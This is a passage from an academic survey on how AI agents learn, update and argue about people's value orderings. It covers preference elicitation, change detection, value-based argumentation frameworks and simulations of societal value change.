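Chaput had tried to identify contexts automatically. Grouping situations by the agent's own internal categories produced 1,826 contexts in 10,000 steps, and 55 per cent of them occurred only once. A clustering algorithm also produced far too many contexts. Users can draw more useful boundaries between contexts because they know that a one-minute difference rarely matters at night, while a small loss of comfort sometimes does.

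To test the method, Chaput acted as the only user. Over 10,000 steps the agent asked 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. The second and third answers covered about 400 and 800 situations. Chaput had set the thresholds so high that every step was a dilemma, so the agent would probably have asked fewer questions with lower thresholds. The agent also removed actions that differed from another action by less than 3 per cent on every setting, which left 2 to 6 actions to choose from instead of 8 to 25.

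The number of questions measures convenience and is a poor measure of accuracy. A user who set every slider to its full range would face one question and then get the same action in every dilemma. Chaput did not report how often a reused answer was the one the user would have given again. The chapter describes three simulated users, including one who favours affordability by day and well-being by night. Their rules give a correct answer for every situation, so they could have been used to measure this, but the published results cover only Chaput's own session.

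### When the user changes their mind

The agent stores an action for each context rather than a value ordering. If a user chooses low consumption on winter nights, the agent doesn't learn whether they did so for the environment or to lower their bill, so it can't work out what they would want if new actions became available. Chaput suggests storing a rule instead, such as "choose the action that is best for well-being", which would be closer to a context-dependent ordering.

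A user who has changed their mind could replace the stored action or move the limits of the context. Chaput writes that this "does not seem technically complicated", although the prototype's interface doesn't offer it. Detecting the change is harder because once a stored context covers a situation, the agent stops asking about it and receives no answers that could reveal new priorities. The user has to notice unwanted behaviour and trace it to an answer they may have given months earlier.

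An agent could occasionally repeat a question that the user has already settled. Doing so once in every 500 reused answers would have added about 20 questions to Chaput's 42. That seems reasonable in a home, where a wrong setting wastes some money or makes the user less comfortable, but the agent would be slow to detect a changed preference in a rarely used context.

The actions also stay fixed after the learning phase. If electricity prices or the building change, the agent needs another learning phase, and a stored action may no longer have the effect the user chose it for. Chaput proposes alternating the two phases. The user's old answers would then need checking too, even if the user's values had not changed.

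### Inferring priorities from behaviour

Asking people directly has drawbacks beyond the interruptions. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that questions about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match what people do. They propose learning from people's actions and from the reasons people give for them, in three steps:

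1. Identification finds the values that are relevant to a decision. The Axies method described earlier belongs here.
2. Estimation works out how each stakeholder ranks those values.
3. Aggregation combines the individual orderings into one for the group.

Liscio and colleagues say that people's value orderings have to be estimated repeatedly, because people are often unaware of their priorities and those priorities change. They imagine a citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online debate on COVID-19 rules. Her estimated ordering differs sharply from everyone else's. The list of values may lack something that matters to her, the software may have misinterpreted her behaviour, or she may dispute the difference. Her software agent would ask her about particular votes and comments to find out which step went wrong.

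Somebody must also decide when an estimate is good enough to use. Liscio and colleagues mention results leveling off as one sign, but it is unreliable if priorities drift. In a plain average, the hundredth answer moves the estimate by at most a hundredth of the scale, so the estimate will level off even if the person's priorities are still changing. It may settle on a mixture of old and new priorities that the person never held.

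### Learning weights for groups of people

A single ordering for a whole society may represent nobody in it, so some researchers look for groups of people with similar priorities. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their program learns one grounding (what the values mean) for everybody and one set of weights (how much each value matters) for each group.

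It learns from comparisons between two courses of action, such as two ways of handling a fire. Each person says which one serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. The program converts scores into predicted preferences with the Bradley-Terry model:

probability of preferring A to B = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The program adjusts the grounding to fit the answers about single values, and the groups' weights to fit the overall preferences. It then moves each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, and repeats both steps. Meanwhile, it learns how to act for each group and asks people to compare examples of the resulting behaviour. Without these new comparisons, it might predict the original ones well but misjudge the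 situations that its own actions lead to.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the program on simulated people in two settings. In one, firefighters weigh professionalism (good practice) against proximity (saving lives regardless of the consequences). In the other, drivers weigh reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The table shows the share of new comparisons in which a group's weights predicted a member's preference.

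| Setting | Simulated people | Different sets of weights | Groups found | Earlier grouping method | Rival method without grouping | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 15 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Drivers | 28 | 14 | 4 to 6 | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |

For the drivers, the method did only modestly better than the rival method, and the program's comfort ordering matched theirs in only 75 per cent of comparisons between trips. The weight it learned for comfort therefore multiplies a rather inaccurate measure of comfort. In the firefighter setting, fewer than half of the groups' learned behaviours achieved exactly the best attainable trade-offs, though most came close.

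The method depends on people's weights staying the same, as they do in the simulation. It puts each person in a single group and uses old and new answers alike to update the weights. The program moves someone to another group only if their pooled answers fit that group better, so it is slow to follow a change in priorities. Suppose a user answers 100 comparisons with a safety weight of 0.6 and then changes to 0.4. The program would need roughly another 100 answers before the new priorities outweighed the old. In the meantime, a group with a weight of 0.5 might fit best, although the user never had that weight.

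The method can also mistake a difference between contexts for a difference between people. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied the earlier grouping method to 388 Swiss train travellers who had made nine choices each. They also examined whether the groups reflected the purpose of the trip. If purpose shapes priorities, the same traveller could belong to one group on a shopping trip and another on a business trip, but the method allows only one group per traveller. Nine choices per person would hardly be enough to estimate two sets of weights, so pooling is understandable. The 2026 study leaves context-dependent value systems to future work.

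### Different weights behind the same choices

Even constant priorities can be hard to infer from a person's choices. In the article with the city and highway example, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network and tried to recover their weights from their routes. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program estimated 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency, and these weights reproduced the driver's routes without error.

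Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so the program could shift weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing the best route. The program ranked the values correctly, but it turned a two-to-one preference for efficiency over comfort into a near tie. A researcher who estimated the weights again a year later and obtained the true ones might conclude that the driver had stopped caring about the environment. Before treating a difference between two estimates as a change in the driver's values, the researcher should check whether one of the two sets of weights would explain the choices from both years.

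The two sets of weights do disagree about some routes. On random pairs of routes, including bad ones the driver would never take, the estimated weights gave the right preference 95 per cent of the time. Asking the driver about a few of the remaining pairs would reveal more than observing another year of ordinary journeys.

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, measured how much such questions help. They returned to the Ultimatum Game and gave each simulated proposer both values and norms, which the earlier simulation had kept in separate agents:

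demand = v × demand that suits the agent's values + (1 − v) × demand that seems normal

The agent's values depend on how much more it cares about wealth than about fairness, and v is the influence of its values relative to norms. Both numbers stay constant, but the demand that seems normal shifts with the replies the agent receives, so its demands can change from round to round without any change in its priorities.

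A second program used this formula to try about 19,400 combinations of the two numbers and find those that best fitted a proposer's demands. With data from four rounds or fewer, an average of 69.2 combinations led to the same demand. More rounds helped, but with up to 20 rounds, only about 60 per cent of proposers had a single best combination.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then let the program interact with the proposers in one of two ways. It could play the responder and give unusual replies, such as rejecting a lower demand than any rejected before, or it could ask what the proposer would demand next if an earlier reply had been the opposite.

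| Method, after ten observed rounds | Extra interactions | Proposers with a single best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 57.4% |
| Unusual replies | 8.2 | 86.7% |
| "What if" questions | 1.8 | 83.5% |

Both methods work by making the norm vary more. If every reply is much the same, a selfish agent that follows norms closely can look just like a fairer one that ignores them. The "what if" questions need far fewer interactions, but they suit simulated agents better than people, who would have to remember an earlier round and imagine how they would have reacted.

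Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list the assumption of stable values as a limitation of their study. The unusual replies almost double the number of rounds over which a proposer's priorities must stay constant. This is harmless in a laboratory game, but an assistant that observes one relevant choice a month would take a year and a half to collect 18 choices, and the user's priorities would have to stay constant throughout.

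### What a reversed choice can mean

The phone assistant shows why these ambiguities matter for detecting change. Let w be the user's weight on safety, 1 − w the weight on privacy, and s the amount that sharing a location adds to safety. Sharing damages privacy fully, so the user shares only if

w × s > 1 − w, which means s > (1 − w) / w

With w = 0.6, the user starts sharing when s exceeds 0.67. With w = 0.4, the switch comes at 1.5. (The scale for safety can go above 1 if some dangers are worse than the one in the original example.)

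If someone who used to share refuses once, the assistant can't tell whether their value ordering has changed or their belief about the danger has. To find out, it could describe four situations with different known levels of danger and ask what the user would do in each.

| User | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1.2 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety weight 0.6 | refuse | share | share | share |
| Safety weight 0.4 | refuse | refuse | refuse | share |
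| Safety weight 0.6, but now thinks the area is safer | refuse | share | share | share |

The last user refuses in daily life because the area seems safe, but still gives the old answers when the assistant specifies the danger. The user whose weight has changed answers differently from before at danger levels of 0.8 and 1.2. Asking at 0.5 and 2 would distinguish the two users no better than chance, so the assistant has to ask about levels between the two switching points.

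The test works only if the user accepts the stated levels. A user with a safety weight of 0.6 who thinks sharing provides only four ninths of the stated protection would switch at 0.67 / (4/9) = 1.5. This user would give the same answers at every level of danger as someone with a weight of 0.4 who accepts the stated levels, so asking more questions about location sharing could not tell them apart.

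The assistant would have to ask about the protection itself, or look at another decision where safety and privacy conflict, such as installing a camera at the front door. A lower weight on safety should affect that decision even though doubts about location sharing shouldn't. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues already use separate comparisons for each value, but detecting this change would require asking the user how much safer one option is, not just which is safer, because a uniform discount doesn't change which option is safer.

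### Real change and unsteady answers

People also contradict themselves without having changed their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions over about two weeks, and 404 people gave valid answers in at least three sessions. A person's weights on these features work like weights on values. Because each question states the facts, new information about the patients can't explain a changed answer.

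Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a different layout each time. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were more consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient than when the features conflicted. This is consistent with stable weights and some noise, since a small lapse is enough to change a close decision.

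To look for changes in the weights, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). As in the panel surveys, noise alone should lower agreement about equally at short and long intervals, so the decline suggests that the weights did change somewhat. Growing boredom could also explain it.

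Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures. The largest group, 153 people, was unsteady in both its answers and its models. They report that these people substantially changed how important they considered different features over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between session and "model shift". This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because model shift is a running total of squared differences between sessions and would rise even if those differences were pure noise. The group also answered faster than people whose answers were unsteady but whose models were stable, which suggests carelessness.

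Prediction errors give better evidence of change in this group. In three of the four sessions tested, models trained on one session made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. Constant noise would have produced the same error rate however far ahead they predicted. Overall, models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in this group than among the 147 people who were steady on both measures.

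The steady participants also came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case an assistant should follow their earlier choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. All these changes occurred within two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about the slower changes that panel surveys measure.

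### Finding the moment of change

Statisticians have developed methods for finding a change point, the moment when data begin to follow a different pattern. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (2024) divides a sequence of comparisons between two options into segments, keeps the parameters constant within each segment, and estimates the number and timing of the changes. Covariates are known features of the options, such as the cost of a route. According to *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022), researchers have studied change points since the 1940s but had done little work on pairwise comparisons.

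*Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) tests whether some set of stable preferences could explain all the choices before a given date and another set all those after it. The test doesn't assume a particular scoring formula. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (2018) treats a user of a recommender system as being in one of several unobserved states, each with its own pattern of choices. It compares this approach with two simpler ones. One keeps a running sum and signals a change when the sum passes a limit, and the other looks for the date that best divides the history into two dissimilar parts.

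None of these methods is designed to learn value orderings, but a modeller could apply them to value weights. A method designed for abrupt changes would describe ten years of gradual drift as a series of jumps. If a user ranks privacy first at work and safety first at home, and the model leaves out location, a method based on segments might report a change twice a day. A hidden Markov model handles this better because it allows the user to return to an earlier state. If the model leaves out the level of danger, any of the methods may report new priorities when only the neighbourhood has changed.

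An assistant takes longer to detect a change when the user's choices are noisier. Suppose the user's safety weight is either still 0.6 or has dropped to 0.4, and the user acts against their weights one time in ten. At a danger level of 1, a refusal is nine times as likely with the lower weight as with the higher one. If the assistant starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a change, three refusals in a row bring them to 1,000 to 729, still slightly against. A fourth makes a change more than six times as likely as no change. If the user acts against their weights one time in five, each refusal multiplies the odds of a change by only four, and six in a row bring them to about four to one in favor. Refusals at a danger level of 0.5 wouldn't change the odds, because the user would refuse with either weight.

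An assistant can avoid testing for changes by giving recent choices more influence, an approach that Keswani and colleagues mention for cases of genuine change. But this makes the estimate less precise. If each choice counts for 90 per cent as much as the one after it, the estimate is never more precise than an equally weighted average of about 19 choices, however many years of data the assistant has. For someone whose priorities are steady, this weighting discards most of the evidence. It also gives a recent week of tired or careless answers too much influence.

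After several unexpected refusals, the assistant could ask whether the user feels safer now or has come to care more about privacy. The answer could distinguish between these explanations, which further refusals would support equally. The answer isn't fully reliable, because people often don't know which values lie behind their choices. Liscio and colleagues want software to prompt people to reflect for this reason, but reflection can also lead people to revise their priorities, so an agent that asks may change the ordering it is trying to learn.

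## Orderings that are argued for rather than given

Researchers in computational argumentation, who write programs that weigh competing arguments, often think people settle many of their priorities while arguing about a particular case. On this view, a program should work out the user's value ordering from the arguments and be able to give the reasons for it. Methods that learn the ordering from answers or choices instead assume that the user already has one.

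### Arguments, values and audiences

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) deals with disputes that facts alone can't settle. For example, some people want higher taxes to promote equality, while others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree about the effects of each policy and value both equality and enterprise, yet disagree about which matters more.

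A value-based argumentation framework contains a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, a set of values, and a rule that assigns one value to each argument. It also contains a set of audiences. An audience is simply a value ordering, so a person whose ordering changes becomes a different audience. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the audience:

x defeats y for an audience if x attacks y and the audience does not rank y's value above x's value

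An attack fails if the attacking argument promotes a less important value than the argument it attacks. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds. To find which arguments an audience accepts, a program deletes the failed attacks, accepts every argument that is no longer attacked, and removes the arguments that these defeat. It repeats the last two steps until it has accepted or removed every argument. Bench-Capon proves that each complete ordering of values leads to exactly one set of accepted arguments, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

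### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may take the insulin to save his life | life | E |
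| B: Taking it infringes Carla's property rights | property | A |
| C: If Hal compensates Carla, he doesn't infringe her rights | property | B, F |
| D: Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal may take it even if he can't pay | life | C |
| E: Poverty is no defence for theft | property | D |
| F: Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life | life | A |
| G: Carla has plenty of insulin | fact | F, H |
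| H: Carla has none to spare | fact | G |

With only the first three arguments, the ordering of values makes no difference. C defeats B because both promote property, and nothing else attacks A. Every audience therefore accepts A and C, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. The philosopher Jules Coleman held this view.

George Christie objected with D, the argument that if a poor Hal needn't pay, a rich one has no obligation to pay either. An audience that ranks life above property now accepts A, B and D. It accepts B because D defeats C, but B can't defeat A. For this audience, Hal infringes Carla's rights but is allowed to, and he owes her nothing. An audience that ranks property first accepts A, C and D. For this audience, D is too weak to defeat C, so Hal must pay.

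Both audiences still accept argument A. An argument is "objectively acceptable" in Bench-Capon's terms if every audience accepts it and "subjectively acceptable" if only some do. Hal would still be permitted to take the insulin however the ordering of values changed, so a modeller needs to know the ordering only to settle the question of compensation.

### New facts and new orderings

The answer also depends on whether Carla needs the insulin herself. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first, because preferring life to the facts would be wishful thinking. With all eight arguments, the audiences accept the following:

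| Carla's supply | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty (G) | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |
| None to spare (H) | B, D, E, F, H | A, C, E, H |

(Bench-Capon's list for the lower left case omits E, but E belongs there by the definitions, because F defeats its only attacker.)

Hal may take the insulin in three of the four cases. Surprisingly, the audience that ranks life first is the one that forbids him to save his own. For that audience, the danger to Carla (F) defeats Hal's argument for taking the insulin (A) because both arguments concern life, and the promise of compensation can't defeat F because it rests on property. If the audience ranks property first, compensation does defeat F. The surprising result arises because the single value "life" covers both Hal's life and Carla's.

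An adviser that used to accept A may now reject it for either of two reasons. If it always ranked life first and has just learned that Carla has no spare supply, H has replaced G among the accepted arguments, while B and D remain. If it already knew about Carla's supply but used to rank property first, B and D have replaced C, while H remains. The verdict on A is the same in both cases, but a record of the accepted arguments can show whether the adviser learned a new fact or adopted a new ordering.

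This works less well when facts are a matter of degree. The framework ranks values but does not quantify how much an action promotes them, so a slight risk to life counts as much as certain death. When the danger to the phone assistant's user falls, a modeller has to add an argument that it is now too small to matter. *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* (Modgil and Bench-Capon, 2007) leaves adding degrees to its version of the framework for future work.

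### Deriving an ordering from a position

In these examples the audience's ordering is an input. In *Explaining preferences with argument positions*, Doutre, Bench-Capon and Dunne (2005) instead treat it as a result of reasoning. They follow the philosopher John Searle, who held that people's ordered preferences usually come from reasoning about what to do. Seligman and Katz reached a similar view from their ranking experiments.

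People usually come to a debate wanting certain conclusions. A politician may refuse to accept any argument for raising taxes, insist on the arguments for a few central policies, and be flexible about the rest. The method therefore starts by sorting arguments into desired, rejected and optional ones. A position consists of all the desired arguments and any optional ones needed to defend them. At least one audience must be able to hold it without contradiction.

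Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, turn the search for a position into a game. An opponent names an argument that defeats part of the position. The proponent tries four replies in turn:

1. Add an optional argument that defeats the attacker under the preferences declared so far.
2. Declare that the value under attack matters more than the attacker's value.
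3. Add an optional argument and declare a preference that allows it to defeat the attacker.
4. Add an optional argument that clashes with the position, and declare the preferences needed to reconcile them.

This sequence keeps the proponent's commitments small. Every declared preference applies for the rest of the game, and the preferences must not form a cycle.

Bench-Capon and colleagues revisit the insulin case with separate values for each person's life and wealth. Hal and Carla both have money. The table shows what Hal has to declare to defend each of two positions.

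| Hal's position | Objection | Preference that Hal declares |
|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin and compensate Carla | Carla would lose wealth | Hal's life above Carla's wealth |
| | Hal would lose wealth | Carla's life above Hal's wealth |
| Take the insulin and keep the money | Carla would have to buy insulin | Hal's wealth above Carla's wealth |
| | Carla would lose wealth | Hal's life above Carla's wealth |

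The facts are the same in both games, and only Hal's wish to keep his money has changed. The method finds preferences to support that wish. These preferences are also incomplete, because Hal never has to say whether his money matters more than Carla's life.

A related procedure starts from all the arguments a person accepts and looks for an ordering of values that explains them. If the person accepts both an argument and its attacker, they must rank the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Accepting A despite B therefore requires ranking life above property, and if the same person also accepts C despite D, which requires the reverse, no ordering fits and the procedure reports failure. The procedure is fast, but it needs the complete set of accepted arguments. Finding out whether any ordering supports one particular argument is much harder in general, because a program may have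 to try a large share of the possible orderings, of which there are 24 for four values and more than 3.6 million for Schwartz's ten.

### Arguing about the ordering itself

A declared preference explains Hal's choice, but Hal gives no reason for the preference. Modgil (2009), in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, allows arguments to state preferences between other arguments, so that people can dispute the preferences too. An extended argumentation framework has three parts: arguments, attacks between arguments, and attacks on those attacks. An attack on an attack cancels it without disputing either of the arguments involved. Defeat then depends on which other arguments someone holds:

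x defeats y relative to a set of arguments S if x attacks y and no argument in S attacks that attack

If one argument cancels x's attack on y and another cancels y's attack on x, they express opposite preferences and must attack each other.

Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate this with two weather forecasts, in which the BBC predicts sunshine and CNN predicts rain. One speaker trusts the BBC more. The other replies that statistics show CNN is more accurate, and adds that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This cancels the attack from the preference for the BBC on the preference for CNN, so both speakers should expect rain.

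The same structure works for values. Suppose the phone assistant must decide whether to share its user's location with the user's parents.

| Label | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Sharing the location promotes safety | Withhold |
| Withhold | Keeping the location secret promotes privacy | Share |
| Safety first | Safety matters more than privacy | Privacy first; the attack of Withhold on Share |
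| Privacy first | Privacy matters more than safety | Safety first; the attack of Share on Withhold |
| Child | The user is a child, and parents are responsible for a child's safety | The attack of Privacy first on Safety first |
| Adult | The user is an adult, and adults decide who knows where they are | The attack of Safety first on Privacy first |

When the user is twelve, only Child applies. It protects Safety first, which defeats Privacy first and protects Share, so the assistant shares the location. When the user is twenty, only Adult applies, and by the corresponding steps the assistant withholds the location. The danger to the user and the amount that sharing reveals may be the same at both ages. The ordering changes because Adult applies instead of Child, and both are part of the framework.

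A table with one ordering for children and another for adults would give the same answers, but it wouldn't show that the ordering for children depends on the parents' responsibility. If a court took custody away from the parents, that fact would defeat Child, and safety would lose its priority. With neither Child nor Adult, the framework supports two answers equally well, so the assistant knows to ask.

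Making preferences into arguments also avoids unnecessary commitments. In the game by Bench-Capon and colleagues, people may have to declare a preference to defend an argument that every audience accepts. Modgil and Bench-Capon's version lets them withdraw the preference if another defence works. Without this option, an assistant that remembers its user's priorities would store a preference that the decision never depended on.

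Reasons for an ordering can also conflict. For example, a sixteen-year-old is still a child in law but is old enough to expect some privacy. A modeller can add arguments about which consideration matters more, and then arguments about those arguments. In the layered frameworks that Modgil and Bench-Capon use for values, the top layer contains no attacks on attacks, so a conflict there stays unresolved unless someone adds an argument that defeats one side outright. Part of the ordering may therefore still have to be given.

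*Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences* (Bernreiter, Dvořák and Woltran, 2022) gives each set of arguments its own preference relation, so a preference can depend on which other arguments a person accepts, much as a context-dependent ordering depends on the situation.

### Norms that develop as values are added

Arguments can also introduce new values. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms* starts from the fable of the ant, who stores food for the winter, and the grasshopper, who plays all summer and starves. At first the only values are life and pleasure, each for oneself and for the other agent. Playing in summer gives pleasure but risks death in winter, so agents who rank their own life above pleasure should work. A society of such agents could adopt a norm that forbids playing.

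The norm is likely to break down unless someone punishes those who play, and the obvious punishment is to refuse them food. With the original values, an ant could justify this only by ranking its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life, which seems selfish. Bench-Capon therefore adds justice and ranks it above the grasshopper's life. Adding mercy and ranking it above justice leads to a gentler norm, under which the ant must meet the first request for food but no later ones.

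This society survives, but it has little pleasure and no variety. Bench-Capon imagines critics who divide pleasure into bodily pleasure, culture and frivolity so that some play becomes acceptable. Differences in power add deference and generosity to the values, and trade adds honesty. The final ordering is life, honesty, culture, generosity, deference, justice, pleasure, frivolity.

Most of the change comes from adding values and splitting old ones. Life, culture, pleasure and frivolity keep the same relative order once they are all present. Justice begins above another agent's life and ends well below life, but these positions are hard to compare because by then Bench-Capon no longer distinguishes between one's own life and somebody else's.

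The sequence shows how new values could support new norms, but it doesn't explain why a society would adopt one value rather than another. Bench-Capon introduces justice because the norm needs a respectable justification, and the next society could justify a harsher norm in the same way.

### Several stakeholders in one house

Hal can choose his own preferences, but a shared system has to act for people who disagree. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) design an adviser that combines arguments from several stakeholders. Their example is a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and the police.

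The law supplies an argument for calling the police, based on health and legality. The parents argue that they should deal with the matter themselves, appealing to health, responsibility and autonomy. The manufacturer also opposes calling the police, for the sake of its customers and their privacy. The teenager argues that medical use would not be illegal, but the home's sensors indicate that the use is recreational.

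The adviser first ignores the values and finds the sets of arguments that can stand together. One set supports calling the police and the other opposes it. It then compares the values behind the two sets, using an ordering that runs from legality through responsibility, privacy, autonomy and good to consumers to health. Liao and colleagues consider two rules for the comparison:

- By the "democratic" rule, one set is at least as good as another if each value in the other set has a match in the first that ranks at least as high. The police option wins because legality ranks first.
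- By the "elitist" rule, it is enough that every value in one set ranks at least as high as some single value in the other. The options tie, because both include health, the lowest value.

The same ordering can lead to a call to the police or to a tie, depending on the rule. If responsibility moved above legality, the democratic rule would favour leaving the matter to the parents. Evidence of medical use would have the same effect without changing the ordering, because the teenager's argument would then defeat the law's.

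Liao and colleagues assume that the system already has this ordering. The stakeholders can argue about the police but cannot argue about whether legality should come first, which is where the parents and the law are most likely to differ. The adviser could use extended frameworks to let them argue about the ordering, but the stakeholders would then need an agreed way to settle conflicts at the top layer. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version of the system, which the University of Luxembourg describes as an incremental approach to resolving conflicts.

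### Exceptions and convenient orderings

An argued ordering can help distinguish a justified exception from an inconsistency. Suppose the phone assistant's user normally ranks safety first but refuses to share their location with a brother. If the user accepts an argument that this brother has misused such information before, the refusal has a reason, and the same reason should apply the next time the brother asks. If the user accepts no such argument and no single ordering fits all their answers, the answers are inconsistent. *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) similarly uses attacks on attacks to represent exceptions to norms. These arguments are the kind of evidence that the kidney study found missing from people's choices, although a reason someone gives afterwards may not be the one that moved them.

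Someone has to supply the arguments, and omitting one can change the outcome. Without F, Hal may take the insulin under either ordering, even if Carla has none to spare. Bench-Capon assumes that the disputants agree on which arguments exist and which attack which. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a template for generating arguments: in these circumstances, this action will bring about a new situation, which achieves a goal, which promotes a value. A program that uses the template needs a model of the actions and their effects, so it can't generate arguments about consequences the model leaves out.

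The more serious weakness is that an agent can argue for whichever ordering is convenient. Hal did so when he wanted to keep his money, and Bench-Capon and colleagues present a similar use as an advantage in law, where a party can find out which value preferences it needs to win. The ban on circular preferences gives some protection within one debate, but none across debates if the agent starts each one with no commitments. Hal could then put his own wealth above Carla's today and reverse the two when she needs his insulin.

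Keeping old commitments forever would prevent this but would also prevent any genuine change of priorities. A reasonable compromise is to keep them but require each departure to be justified by an argument that others can attack. A designer could also rule out some orderings in advance. In the paper on norms, Bench-Capon mentions an earlier proposal that a moral agent should not rank its own lesser values above more important values of others. This would stop Hal from ranking his money above Carla's life, but not from ranking it above her money.

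Bench-Capon, Bench-Capon and colleagues, and Modgil and Bench-Capon support their frameworks with proofs and worked examples, and report no experiments with people or simulated societies. The proofs show that the game finds a defensible position whenever one exists and never returns an indefensible one. They can't show that people form priorities in this way, or that an ordering derived from one debate predicts what the same person will accept in another. Researchers could test that prediction by deriving a person's ordering from their arguments about one dilemma and using it to predict their answer to a new dilemma with the same values.

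## Societies whose values change

Bench-Capon's fable of the ant and the grasshopper doesn't explain why a society adopts a particular new value. Some philosophers of technology argue that people adopt new values to deal with problems their old values are inadequate for, such as the pollution from a power station. This idea is specific enough to simulate. Other researchers have designed ways to record a community's changing values, or to keep its values and rules consistent with each other, but they haven't yet specified what makes the values change or how fast.

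### Values as tools

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, start from the work of the philosopher John Dewey. They treat values as tools that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. A value helps people notice what matters in a situation, judge it, think of a response, and justify their choice. On this pragmatist account, values change when they no longer do these jobs well.

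Value change begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate this with Jane and her brother Bob, who have four slices of bread for lunch. Jane is very hungry and wants all four, but she also believes in sharing fairly. After some thought she takes three, because she is hungrier than Bob. For this lunch, she has reinterpreted fairness as sharing in proportion to need.

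Van de Poel and Kudina call the change value dynamism if the new interpretation of fairness applies only to that lunch. They call it value adaptation if many people reach similar conclusions about many goods, so that "fair" generally comes to mean "according to need". They also imagine a society with no notion of fairness, where people who keep all the food repeatedly anger those who have none. Somebody tries sharing, it works, and the practice spreads until people have a new general value, a process they call value emergence.

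New technology often creates the unease that starts the process. When Google introduced Glass, goggles with a camera, in 2013, the company understood privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. This didn't help people nearby, who couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming them, and they began to describe privacy in other ways. Van de Poel and Kudina use sustainability as their example of emergence, although they trace the word to German forestry in 1713 and similar worries to Plato. They admit that such classifications are debatable. The European "right to be forgotten" of 2014, for example, could count as any of the three kinds of change.

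Jane changes the grounding of fairness, and a society that adopts sustainability changes its set of values. Van de Poel and Kudina also allow for changes in how values are ordered. They cite research suggesting that health and safety gained importance relative to privacy and economic welfare early in the COVID-19 pandemic and later lost part of that gain.

### From coal to wind

To find out whether this account can reproduce familiar kinds of social change, de Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, built an agent-based model of a society that uses technologies. It runs in a loop:

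1. The society has needs, such as energy. An agent picks a technology that meets a need, preferring one that the society's values make acceptable and that agents have often used before.
2. Using the technology can worsen a moral problem, whose severity runs from 0 to 10. The side effects shrink as agents gain experience with the technology.
3. Past a first threshold of severity, the problem exists but is latent. Agents can recognise it if their society has the relevant value. Otherwise they notice it only when it passes a higher threshold.
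4. An agent who perceives the problem responds in one of three ways. It can raise the importance of the relevant value for a while, raise it lastingly, or try to invent a technology that fits the society's current values.
5. The new values or inventions change which technologies are acceptable, and the agents choose again.

Values fade if the problems they concern haven't occurred for some time, so even a "permanent" rise in importance may not last. A setting called value memory determines how quickly they fade.

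De Wildt and van de Poel use energy supply to explain the loop. The society in their example starts with two values, safety and reliability, and has access to coal and nuclear power.

| Stage | Values | Energy technology | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | safety, reliability | coal, because nuclear power seems unacceptable | pollution, which nobody yet sees as a moral problem |
| Pollution passes the higher threshold | safety, reliability, sustainability | coal becomes less acceptable and nuclear power more so | pollution, which people now perceive as a problem |
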